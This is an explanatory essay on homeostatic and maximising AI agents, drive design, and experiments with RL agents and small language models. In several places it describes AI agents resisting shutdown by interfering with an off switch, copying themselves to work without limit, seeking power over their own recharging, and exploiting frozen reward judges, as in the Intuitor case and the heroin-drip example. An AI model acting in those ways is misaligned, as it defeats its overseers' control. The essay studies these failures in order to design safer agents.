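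The minimising agent can also stop if building each reserve has a downside for it. If that downside is as bad for it as 0.3 percentage points of risk, it will build four reserves, because a fifth would reduce the risk by only 0.25 points. But it will build more as it becomes more capable and the downside shrinks. If the downside becomes a thousand times smaller, it will build 14. The increase is modest because each reserve in this example reduces the risk by much less than the one before. If the risk fell more slowly with each reserve, the same change would lead to far more building.

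The threshold also needs a time span. A 4% monthly risk compounds to about 39% over a year, if the months are independent. Keeping the total risk below 5% takes five reserves over a year and 11 over a century. A designer who writes "below 5%" without a period therefore leaves it largely open how many reserves the agent will seek.

An agent can't reduce every risk by building up reserves. Suppose there is also a 6% chance each month that engineers will switch the agent off, and it counts this as a failure to meet its needs. No amount of reserves will bring its total risk below the 5% at which it would stop, so it could get there only by interfering with the switch. An agent with a threshold is safe only if it can reach the threshold by acceptable means, or if it doesn't count the risks that people want to control.

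Critics add that an agent which doesn't try to minimise future imbalance will be too short-sighted to accomplish much. The example suggests otherwise, since the agent with a threshold can plan just as skilfully until the risk reaches 5%, and does less because it stops sooner. The critics' more serious objection is that ordinary training, which rewards results, would not produce great skill and modest aims together, although they think a designer might combine them deliberately.

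Both sides cite human behaviour as evidence. Those who think satisfiable needs make agents safer note that a landlord wants money mainly for food, status and other satisfiable needs, and that a political party sure of winning half the votes doesn't try to win all of them. Critics reply that people who amass fortunes or win wars pursue money, power and security very hard, and that less driven people usually achieve less. Human behaviour doesn't settle the question, because the same person can have both kinds of desire, such as a hunger that one dinner satisfies and a desire for wealth that no amount satisfies.

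### Would competition reward agents that never have enough?

Critics expect that if many kinds of agent compete for resources, the survivors will be those that plan furthest ahead and try hardest to survive. Other agents could then displace the homeostatic ones that careful designers build. Supporters agree that agents trying to survive will do best, but see no reason for these agents also to want endless paperclips, since a separate limitless goal would hinder them.

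This answer works against the paperclip maximiser, but it leaves much of the safety concern unresolved. Like the agent that minimises its risk of shortage, an agent that tries above all to survive can always use another reserve. Competition could therefore turn satisfiable needs into an unlimited demand for security without adding any new goal.

Supporters of homeostatic agents have a stronger argument based on trade. If others can predict when an agent will break an agreement, they will offer it better terms, and this advantage may outweigh what it loses by hoarding less. Critics reply that maximisers could set up their own arrangements for cooperating and outcompete homeostatic agents as a group. Supporters doubt this would be easy when each agent understands only its own field. For example, an agent that maximises a company's share price would struggle to predict when its interests would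 conflict with those of an agent that maximises the number of sand crabs.

Companies provide some evidence for each side. Supporters of homeostatic agents regard most of the people and institutions they deal with as homeostatic, but they concede that some corporations keep acquiring resources with undiminished appetite. The effect of competition will depend on who decides which agents survive. A few developers with that control could keep the agents with modest needs, but if agents compete freely and can modify themselves, selection will have more influence than the original design.

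### Easier to predict, easier to exploit

Anyone who knows what an agent needs can exploit those needs. Suppose the office robot also guards a door at night and leaves for its charger when its battery falls below 30%. A thief who can drain the battery, or make its gauge read low, can choose when the door is unguarded.

Supporters reply that maximisers have the same weakness, since an opponent can exploit errors in a maximiser's model of the world. This is true, but critics point out that the predictability said to make homeostatic agents good partners also makes the problem worse for them. If a partner can list the situations in which an agent will act against its interests, an enemy can make the same list.

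A fixed and public set of needs is a real disadvantage for an agent that screens messages for fraud or defends a network. It matters less for an assistant that books meetings, because few adversaries would study its needs. A designer could keep the exact thresholds secret or vary them, but this would also make the agent harder for its partners to predict.

### The tireless helper

A commenter on Pihlakas's essay raised a problem that would remain even if the agent had no wish to do more. Imagine an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its own program and remove the copy's aversion to effort. The copy would then work without rest to raise the chance that the bin holds the right number, from 99.99% to 99.9999% and beyond. The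 commenter argued that giving the AI other needs doesn't help much, because it can meet them while the copy builds the fortress.

Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and described homeostasis as one of several properties a safe agent must have. But he disputed that the copy would have no drawbacks for the original. The copy's work uses resources and has side effects, and a well-built agent would consider how these affect its other needs before launching the copy. The copy should also have several objectives of its own, so that at some point improving the walls becomes less useful than doing something else. He added that the people who ordered 100 paperclips probably want to take them away, so an agent that builds a permanent fortress has misunderstood the task.

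His point about side effects is sound if the agent has needs that a runaway copy would damage. But his description of a well-built copy assumes that the original cares how it is built, and the commenter's AI doesn't. A stopping rule protects more directly. An AI that is content with a 99% chance of having 100 paperclips gains nothing from a tireless helper if the chance is already 99.9%, whereas one that wants as much certainty as it can get without effort would still benefit from the helper.

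Another commenter supported homeostatic designs for agents of roughly human ability that cannot make many copies of themselves. This limit is reasonable because the effort a task takes restrains an agent most when it has to do the work itself.

### What standard learning programs did with a limit

All of this assumes that an agent has learned to treat its needs as satisfiable. Pihlakas (2025), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, tested that assumption in runs of 400 steps in small grid worlds, each five squares by five inside the walls. In the simplest version, the agent scores points for eating, and more is always better. In the homeostatic versions, it loses points whenever its level of food, or of food and drink, is too low or too high.

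The tests covered three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each trained for about a million steps per trial. They also covered the language model GPT-4o mini, whose only extra training was one practice round of 400 steps in which it could see its rewards. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between rounds.

| Agent | Unlimited food | Food with a limit | Food and drink with limits |
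|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN, with its simplest network | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o mini (one trial) | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Follows hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini collected unlimited food almost perfectly, yet did no better than chance once food had a limit. The hand-written rules show that the task is solvable. Keeping the layout fixed helped a little, but the best score with one limited need was still −72.91.

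At least some of these agents probably starved rather than eating without limit. GPT-4o mini and two versions of A2C all scored exactly −92.75, although A2C was in the fixed layout and GPT-4o mini in a changing one. With two needs, GPT-4o mini and all three versions of A2C scored exactly twice that. An agent that never ate or drank would get the same score in any layout, while the score of one that overate would depend on how soon it found the food.

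The results are therefore good evidence that standard programs don't automatically learn to keep a variable in range, but weaker evidence that they are greedy. Reinforcement learning can still teach a program to keep variables in range. Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals, for example, learned to balance two nutrients, though they got a large reward at each meal they needed, which is probably easier to learn from than a steady penalty.

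Greed is a better explanation for DQN's low scores in another of the grid worlds, where food grows back faster if more of it is left. DQN scored between 1.03 and 1.91, while the random agent scored 9.04. The random agent took a while to find the food, so the food had time to spread across the map.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN did notably well in 95% of trials and badly in the other 5%, a failure rate that may be too high for an agent that people intend to leave running for years.

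### Language models with one need and with two

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map and gave language models only numbers. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in 10 runs of 100 steps for each task. In the homeostatic tasks, the program reported the level of one or two variables, and the model replied with how much to consume. Each level then rose or fell by a random amount. The model could raise a level by consuming, but if a level was too high, it could only wait for it to fall.

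Both models mostly kept a single variable near its target, waiting when it was too high. With two variables, they sometimes drove one far above its target, even though the variables were independent and the models could have treated each as a separate copy of the task they had already managed.

In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini at first kept both variables within a few units of their target of 100. By step 26 it had pushed the second variable 284 units too high. From step 31 it raised its consumption by five units at a time, to 15, 20, 25 and so on, with a few interruptions. It consumed 325 units at step 99, and the second variable ended the run 10,978 units above its target, while the first was only 3 units from its own. In another run, GPT-4o mini handled both variables well for about 40 steps before one began to climb, finishing 227 units too high.

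The reward may have encouraged this slightly. Each unit consumed earned 1 point, and the instructions were to "optimise for the best rewards". But at every step, the model lost 10 points for each unit by which the level was outside the permitted range. At step 99 of the extreme run, it earned 325 points for consuming and lost roughly 110,000 for being over the target. The consumption reward gives the model a reason to consume a little when the level is low, but it can't offset the penalty for consuming this much.

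Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures resemble those of runaway optimisers, systems that keep pushing a single quantity higher. They offer several possible explanations. The models may fall back on a general habit of maximising, or their training may have added up different rewards in a way that favours pursuing just one. Their internal state may also drift over a long, repetitive task. Finally, the models may increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent replies instead of following the instructions.

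The last explanation fits the extreme run best. The supply was unlimited, so a model trying to maximise consumption could have requested a million units on the first step. Instead, the model produced the sequence 15, 20, 25, 30, as a program trained to continue text might do with a list of numbers. A task with a renewable food supply also supports this explanation. GPT-4o mini harvested too little, repeating 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock stood at its maximum of 20, whereas a maximiser would have harvested more. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested so much that the food grew back more slowly, so the two models may have failed for different reasons.

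Repetition doesn't explain everything. Both models could also have repeated themselves with one variable, yet they did well in that case. A later abstract of *BioBlue* leaves the reason open.

A related task set no upper limit on the totals. The model could collect up to 10 units per step, divided between two resources. Each extra unit of a resource was worth less than the one before, so the best plan was to keep the totals about equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its units fairly evenly at first, then put all 10 into the first resource from step 11 onwards. It ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the instructions improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 125 units of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

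These examples show that the failures happened, but not how often, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose them to illustrate types of failure. They gave no overall rates, but others could calculate them from the published logs. Some runs went well to the end.

The experiments are also dated. The paper's February 2026 revision still covers only the original two models, and newer language models are far more capable. A rerun would take little compute, because each run needs only 100 short replies. It would be more informative if consumption earned no reward, so that overshooting had no benefit, and if there were enough runs to estimate how often a model fails.

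## How should drives be built into systems that serve human goals?

A designer can use a drive to give an agent knowledge and skill that a task reward would not teach it. Unless the designer later removes or contains the drive, the agent will keep pursuing it alongside the task, and sometimes instead of the task. Researchers have proposed fading the drive out, confining it to a separate explorer, surrounding it with limits, or letting it change with experience. Confining the drive to a separate explorer has the best experimental support so far, but even with these methods, it is unclear which drives would make a very capable agent safe.

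### When exploring pays more than finishing

Suppose the office robot has to deliver a parcel, and its reward at each step is the task reward plus β times a curiosity reward. Handing the parcel to the right person earns a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. The robot is at that person's door and can either deliver the parcel or wander through unfamiliar corridors, where each step earns a curiosity reward of 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, wandering forever is worth β × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10β. The robot delivers the parcel if β is 0.5, because wandering is then worth 5, but it wanders forever if β is 2, because wandering is then worth 20.

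A very small β causes a different failure. Suppose the robot can also leave the parcel in the post room, which earns 2 points and ends its day. Waiting one more step reduces the value of those 2 points by 0.2, so a robot with a β of 0.1 stops searching and leaves the parcel there. Any β between 0.2 and 1 avoids both failures. But if γ is 0.99, the robot loses less by waiting, and the suitable range falls to between 0.02 and 0.1. No single β suits both values of γ, and a designer can seldom calculate the range in advance.

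It also matters whether the curiosity reward fades. Suppose the reward for wandering halves with every step and β is 3. The robot with a γ of 0.9 earns 3 points and then 1.5, and delivers the parcel when the next step would earn only 0.75, less than the 1 point it would lose by waiting. A fading signal such as learning progress therefore delays the task in this case, while a signal that never fades, such as prediction error in front of a noisy television, can keep the robot from ever doing the task.

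### A learner steered by innate drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch, and it sends rewards to the learning part. On this view, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status largely because their steering parts reward different things.

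The brain's steering part has no direct access to what the learning part has learned. It can respond to low blood sugar, but it can't directly reward getting out of debt, because debt is a learned concept and evolution could not fix in advance which neurons would store it. Engineers have the same difficulty. They can write code that reads a battery gauge, but it is much harder to locate "what my user would want" in a network that has learned its own concepts.

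Byrnes sorts possible drives into three categories:

| Category | Examples | What Byrnes expects |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps attention to people and language | Developers will include them, because the AI won't work otherwise |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, hunger, disgust | Missing unless researchers work out how they function and developers add them |
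| Drives that no human has | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell, doing whatever a supervisor wants | Developers will add whatever seems useful, although nobody knows how to write the last one |

He worries that developers will take the easy route and build AI with curiosity and a commercial goal but no compassion.

Byrnes thinks an agent needs curiosity early in training and can probably do without it later. A beginner knows too little to judge what is worth investigating. An experienced agent trying to invent a solar cell can look for surprises because it has learned that they help. This is Soares's distinction between behaving curiously and valuing curiosity. Sorg and colleagues' simulated birds offer some support, since they gained nothing from a novelty bonus once they could plan far enough ahead. Byrnes also doubts that curiosity is enough even for a beginner, who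 might study the shapes of clouds forever. Newborn babies seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces, and he expects AI to need something similar.

Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-inspired AI, regards curiosity and empowerment as nearly unavoidable in capable agents and unsafe on their own. Both claims are plausible. Knowledge and control help with almost any long project, so the solar-cell inventor will seek them even after its designer switches off the reward for them. Neither signal measures anyone's welfare, as in the case of the assistant that trapped Bob to give Ann another move. Switching off the reward still removes the incentive to explore for its own sake, but the inventor will explore safely only if its goal is safe.

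### LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an agent whose basic drives never change. The computer scientist Yann LeCun calls the part that holds them the intrinsic cost module. It measures the agent's discomfort, and the agent plans so as to keep its discomfort low:

1. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
2. A world model predicts the situations that would follow.
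3. A cost module gives the predicted situations a number, which is high for pain or hunger and low for pleasure.
4. The actor adjusts the sequence to reduce this number, carries out the first action or first few, and plans again.

In LeCun's design, the agent's cost has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Engineers write the intrinsic cost by hand. LeCun suggests that it could rise with low energy or dangerous heat, and fall with new experiences, human company and the sight of people enjoying themselves. The critic is trainable and estimates future intrinsic costs. For example, a robot that leaves its charger at 30% incurs no intrinsic cost yet, but an experienced critic would add a cost because the battery is likely to run flat. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes the critic as the part through which culture, norms and other people influence the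 agent.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. The agent's behaviour can still change, though, because the critic keeps learning and another module, the configurator, can adjust how the intrinsic cost operates from task to task. Two agents with identical drives could therefore come to act quite differently.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argued that several of the suggested drives would work against human control. A robot that dislikes hunger has a reason to make sure it can recharge without anyone's permission. One that dislikes pain has a reason to stop people from causing it, and a curious one has a reason to secure its own supply of new experiences. Removing these three drives would not solve the problem, because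 the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and a wish to invent a better solar cell creates similar reasons to seek power. He also doesn't think kind treatment is enough, because people with no compassion feel hunger and pain too, and they don't reliably repay kindness.

LeCun's design includes social drives, but his paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build one. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether humans nearby are joyful, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. A network learns to predict a combined score, which pain lowers, and the engineers freeze this network inside the cost module.

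Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin drips so that they thank it endlessly. He gives this scene 10 on each of the first four questions and 0 for pain. With equal weights, the total is 40, the best possible score. An ordinary lunch with 8 for interaction, 6 for joy, 9 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain would total 24.

He argues that a robot might do this, not that it certainly would, because the network learned from ordinary scenes, while a planning agent searches through extraordinary ones and favours whichever scores best. If the network or the critic overrates some strange situation, the search will tend to find it. In a small real example, the Intuitor experiments, a language model learned to exploit a frozen judge of its confidence. The experiments also suggest that immutability has a disadvantage LeCun's argument leaves out, since a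 judge that never changes will keep any error the agent discovers.

The argument about hunger is less decisive, because a reason to seek power can be weak. Pihlakas's case for bounded goals applies here, since a robot that accepts a small risk of a flat battery has little to gain by seizing the power supply. But the burden of proof is on the designer. LeCun described his paper as a vision, not a technical blueprint, and a vision can reasonably leave details for later. Byrnes rightly replies that whether a new kind of intelligent agent cares about people is not a detail.

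### Where the two positions stand in 2026

LeCun, now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, lectured at Brown University in April (Brown University, 2026). His slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), still present the 2022 architecture as the long-term vision but describe the agent's aims differently. A task objective scores the outcome of a plan, and guardrail objectives score the predicted steps for safety. The slides don't mention pain, hunger or empathy. LeCun also recommends planning instead of reinforcement learning, which he would use only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't have the predicted result.

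This version better suits systems that serve human goals, because people can change the task without redesigning the agent's drives. It also avoids Byrnes's complaint about hunger, at least for an agent with no hunger term. But somebody still has to write the guardrails, and a guardrail against harming people needs some test for harm in the world model's predictions. A planner can search for errors in that test just as it would in an empathy score.

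LeCun's research still includes drives. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose an agent in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that learns by watching and by acting, and switches between the two according to signals it generates itself. They suggest using a search modelled on evolution to find the controller that produces these signals. Engineers might then be unable to read the agent's motives from its code, whereas they can read them from a handwritten cost function.

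In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) still says that nobody knows which reward function would lead a powerful agent to care about people. For example, a reward function can penalise lying only when it detects a lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught. His companion post, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as evidence that a suitable reward function can exist, and reports some progress towards understanding them. In January 2026 he still held that nobody knew how to write a drive that would reliably keep a powerful AI under control.

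*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might answer Byrnes's criticisms. Its author thinks the exercise is worthwhile even if nobody builds the modified design, because it gives researchers practice at finding flaws in safety proposals written by AI.

### Fading the drive out

The simplest way to follow Byrnes's advice about curiosity is to reduce β during training. Suppose the parcel robot starts with a β of 4, which halves every 1,000 episodes. With γ at 0.9, β falls below 1 after 2,000 episodes, and from then on delivering the parcel is worth more than wandering. With γ at 0.99, β has to fall below 0.1, which takes about 5,300 episodes. The designer doesn't have to find the right weight, because the schedule passes through it. But the robot must find the right door before β gets too low, or it will settle for the post room.

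Fading out the reward for exploring may leave the robot with a habit of wandering, unless wandering reduces its return during further training. The robot may also need to explore again if its building changes after training, so it must learn beforehand to recognise when exploring is useful.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes a drive that fades separately for each goal. The agent chooses its own goals, and prefers those where it expects to do better than its current estimate:

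pull of a goal = value the agent can achieve − value it currently estimates

If the end of a maze is worth 10 and the agent's estimate is 4, its pull on the agent is the difference, 6. Once the agent has learned the route and its estimate reaches 10, the pull is 0 and the agent moves on to something else. This is useful for practice, but a household robot has to keep washing the dishes after it has learned how. Gershman allows for this by mixing in some of the ordinary value. If that value gets a fifth of the weight, the pull is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 at first and 2 once the agent has mastered the maze. His criteria for a good drive include covering many goals and resisting self-deception, but not usefulness to people, so a designer would still have to restrict which goals the agent could choose.

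### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

A designer can avoid choosing β by training two policies, as Keller and colleagues did. An exploration policy is trained on curiosity reward alone, and its experience is used to learn a world model. A task policy is then trained inside that model on task reward alone, and the designer deploys only this second policy.

Their experiments make this the best-tested option, although it worked much better for controlling a body than for playing Craftax. The researchers measured competence but did not test whether the task policy was safer. The argument for its safety is that training never rewarded the task policy for novelty, so there is no reason to expect that it learned to value novelty.

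The two policies have to be truly separate, however, because if they share one network, the explorer's habits could carry over to the task. The explorer is also still drawn to hazards while it runs, as curious agents were in Montezuma's Revenge. A designer can let it explore in a simulation, where a fall does no damage, but the world model will then contain the simulation's errors.

### Limits that task success cannot buy off

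Some machines need a homeostatic drive for as long as they operate, because their batteries never stop draining. The April 2026 review *Interoceptive machine framework* proposes subtracting a cost for internal imbalance from the task reward:

r = task reward − λ × homeostatic cost

The homeostatic penalty grows as variables such as temperature or mechanical strain leave their preferred ranges, and λ sets its weight. The review suggests that this may prevent task success from making up for serious internal instability. Subtracting the penalty isn't enough to guarantee that, because a large enough task reward can still outweigh it. For example, a robot might earn 60 points by running its motor until it overheats, with a homeostatic penalty of 50. With λ at 1, it gains 10 points by overheating. With λ at 2, it would lose 40, but a task worth 110 points would again leave it with a gain of 10.

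If no amount of reward should justify breaking a limit, the designer has to keep that limit out of the reward sum. The agent first rejects every plan it predicts will break the limit, then chooses the best remaining plan. This method is only as reliable as the agent's predictions, and the designer must also decide what the agent should do if every plan breaks a limit.

An unbreakable limit on the robot's own condition may also be wrong for a system that serves people. If the robot can never let its battery fall below 20%, it will turn back to its charger even when it is carrying medicine to someone who urgently needs it. Designers most want unbreakable limits on harm to people, but harm is much harder to measure than battery charge.

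The same review describes a gentler use of internal variables, in which they change how much the agent explores without adding to its reward. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when τ is 1 and 88% of the time when τ is 0.5. An overheating robot could lower τ to choose the actions it rates highly more often. Because the robot gets no reward for staying cool, this drive can't compete with the task. But lowering τ protects the robot only if the actions it already rates highly are safe.

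### Rewards that update with experience

A fixed reward can become harmful when the world changes. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) tested a method called RULE that lets a population of simulated creatures revise its own rewards. The creatures eat plants, reproduce and die, and all learn through one shared policy. At the start, each unit of food earns 0.3 points, an offspring earns 1, and picking up a coin earns 0.3. The coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy.

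Each creature inherits from its mother a weight for each kind of reward and an expectation of how much of that reward it should have collected by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares what it has collected with what was expected and adjusts the weights it passes on, except the penalty for pain, which stays fixed. For example, if it has collected more reward from coins than expected, it passes on a slightly higher weight for coins, and if it has collected less, a slightly lower one.

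This rule contains no information about whether coins are good or bad. A mother who has collected many coins passes on a stronger taste for them. The weights improve because creatures that waste time on coins have fewer offspring, so more of the young inherit weights from mothers who ignored coins.

Bailey then dropped more and more coins into the world. The table shows how many populations survived.

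| Condition | Coins increase slowly | Coins increase quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards, creatures keep learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| RULE | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| RULE, and bodies also evolve | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With fixed rewards, learning only delayed the collapse, because the creatures were still learning to collect coins. With RULE, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04, while the weights for food and offspring hardly changed in the surviving populations. When Bailey made the coins beneficial, their weight rose to its maximum of 1. When the coins carried a mild poison that increased slowly, 9 of 12 populations stopped collecting them in time. None of 12 survived a stronger poison that increased quickly, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the poison's strength from the effect of how quickly it increased.

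The experiment is good evidence that a population can correct a bad reward without a designer's help. But the same process could also remove behaviour that serves human goals. Bailey had trained the creatures to collect coins, and they stopped because it did not help them survive. If office robots revised their rewards this way, and those that lasted longest supplied the weights for new ones, the drive to collect cans would fade because robots that ignored cans would wear out more slowly.

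A designer could let only the robots that users rate highly pass on their weights, or could fix the weight for cans as Bailey fixed the weight for pain. With the first option, robots may learn to influence the ratings instead. The second gives up flexibility where a mistake in the reward would matter most. RULE can adjust only the kinds of reward that its designer has listed. Bailey looked for signs that the creatures were inflating their own rewards and found no systematic increase under stable conditions, but left open whether they would do so in a more complex world.

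### Would a copied drive make an agent value anything?

All these options assume that an agent will have the right motives if the right signal is properly built in. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, the philosopher Alex Kiefer (2025) argues that copying the brain's cost functions is not enough, because living things are driven by a physical tendency towards variety and change, which their bodies and drives channel. Random fluctuations help to produce action in a living cell, but engineers suppress them in a digital computer so that the program runs the same way every time. On this view, a drive written in code constrains a process that has no motivation of its own.

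Kiefer thinks this explains why artificial agents exploit their rewards. A person can come to regret an addiction and change the habits behind it, but a program can evaluate a change to its reward function only by using the function it already has, which gives it no reason to make the change. Kiefer grants that a "paperclip stabilizer", which has a homeostatic goal, may be less threatening than a paperclip maximiser, but thinks homeostatic goals don't solve the problem because the program still can't revise its most basic rules. LeCun made the intrinsic cost immutable as a safeguard, whereas Kiefer sees this kind of rigidity as a sign that there is no subject who cares.

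The argument is hard to test, and parts of it are doubtful. Living hardware doesn't prevent the failure that Kiefer attributes to programs, since one signal can also take over the behaviour of rats given long access to cocaine. The inference from suppressed fluctuations to an absence of values depends on a contested theory of what values are. Kiefer accepts that by this standard plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, so a designer can't use it to judge whether a machine will treat people well.

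Someone building an assistant needs to know what it will do, and a robot that values nothing in Kiefer's sense can still disable its off switch if its planner predicts a lower cost from doing so. Kiefer's better point is that if an agent only appears to care about people, its good behaviour in familiar situations is poor evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar ones. Byrnes reaches the same worry without any theory of life, using the example of the frozen network that gives its highest score to the heroin drip.
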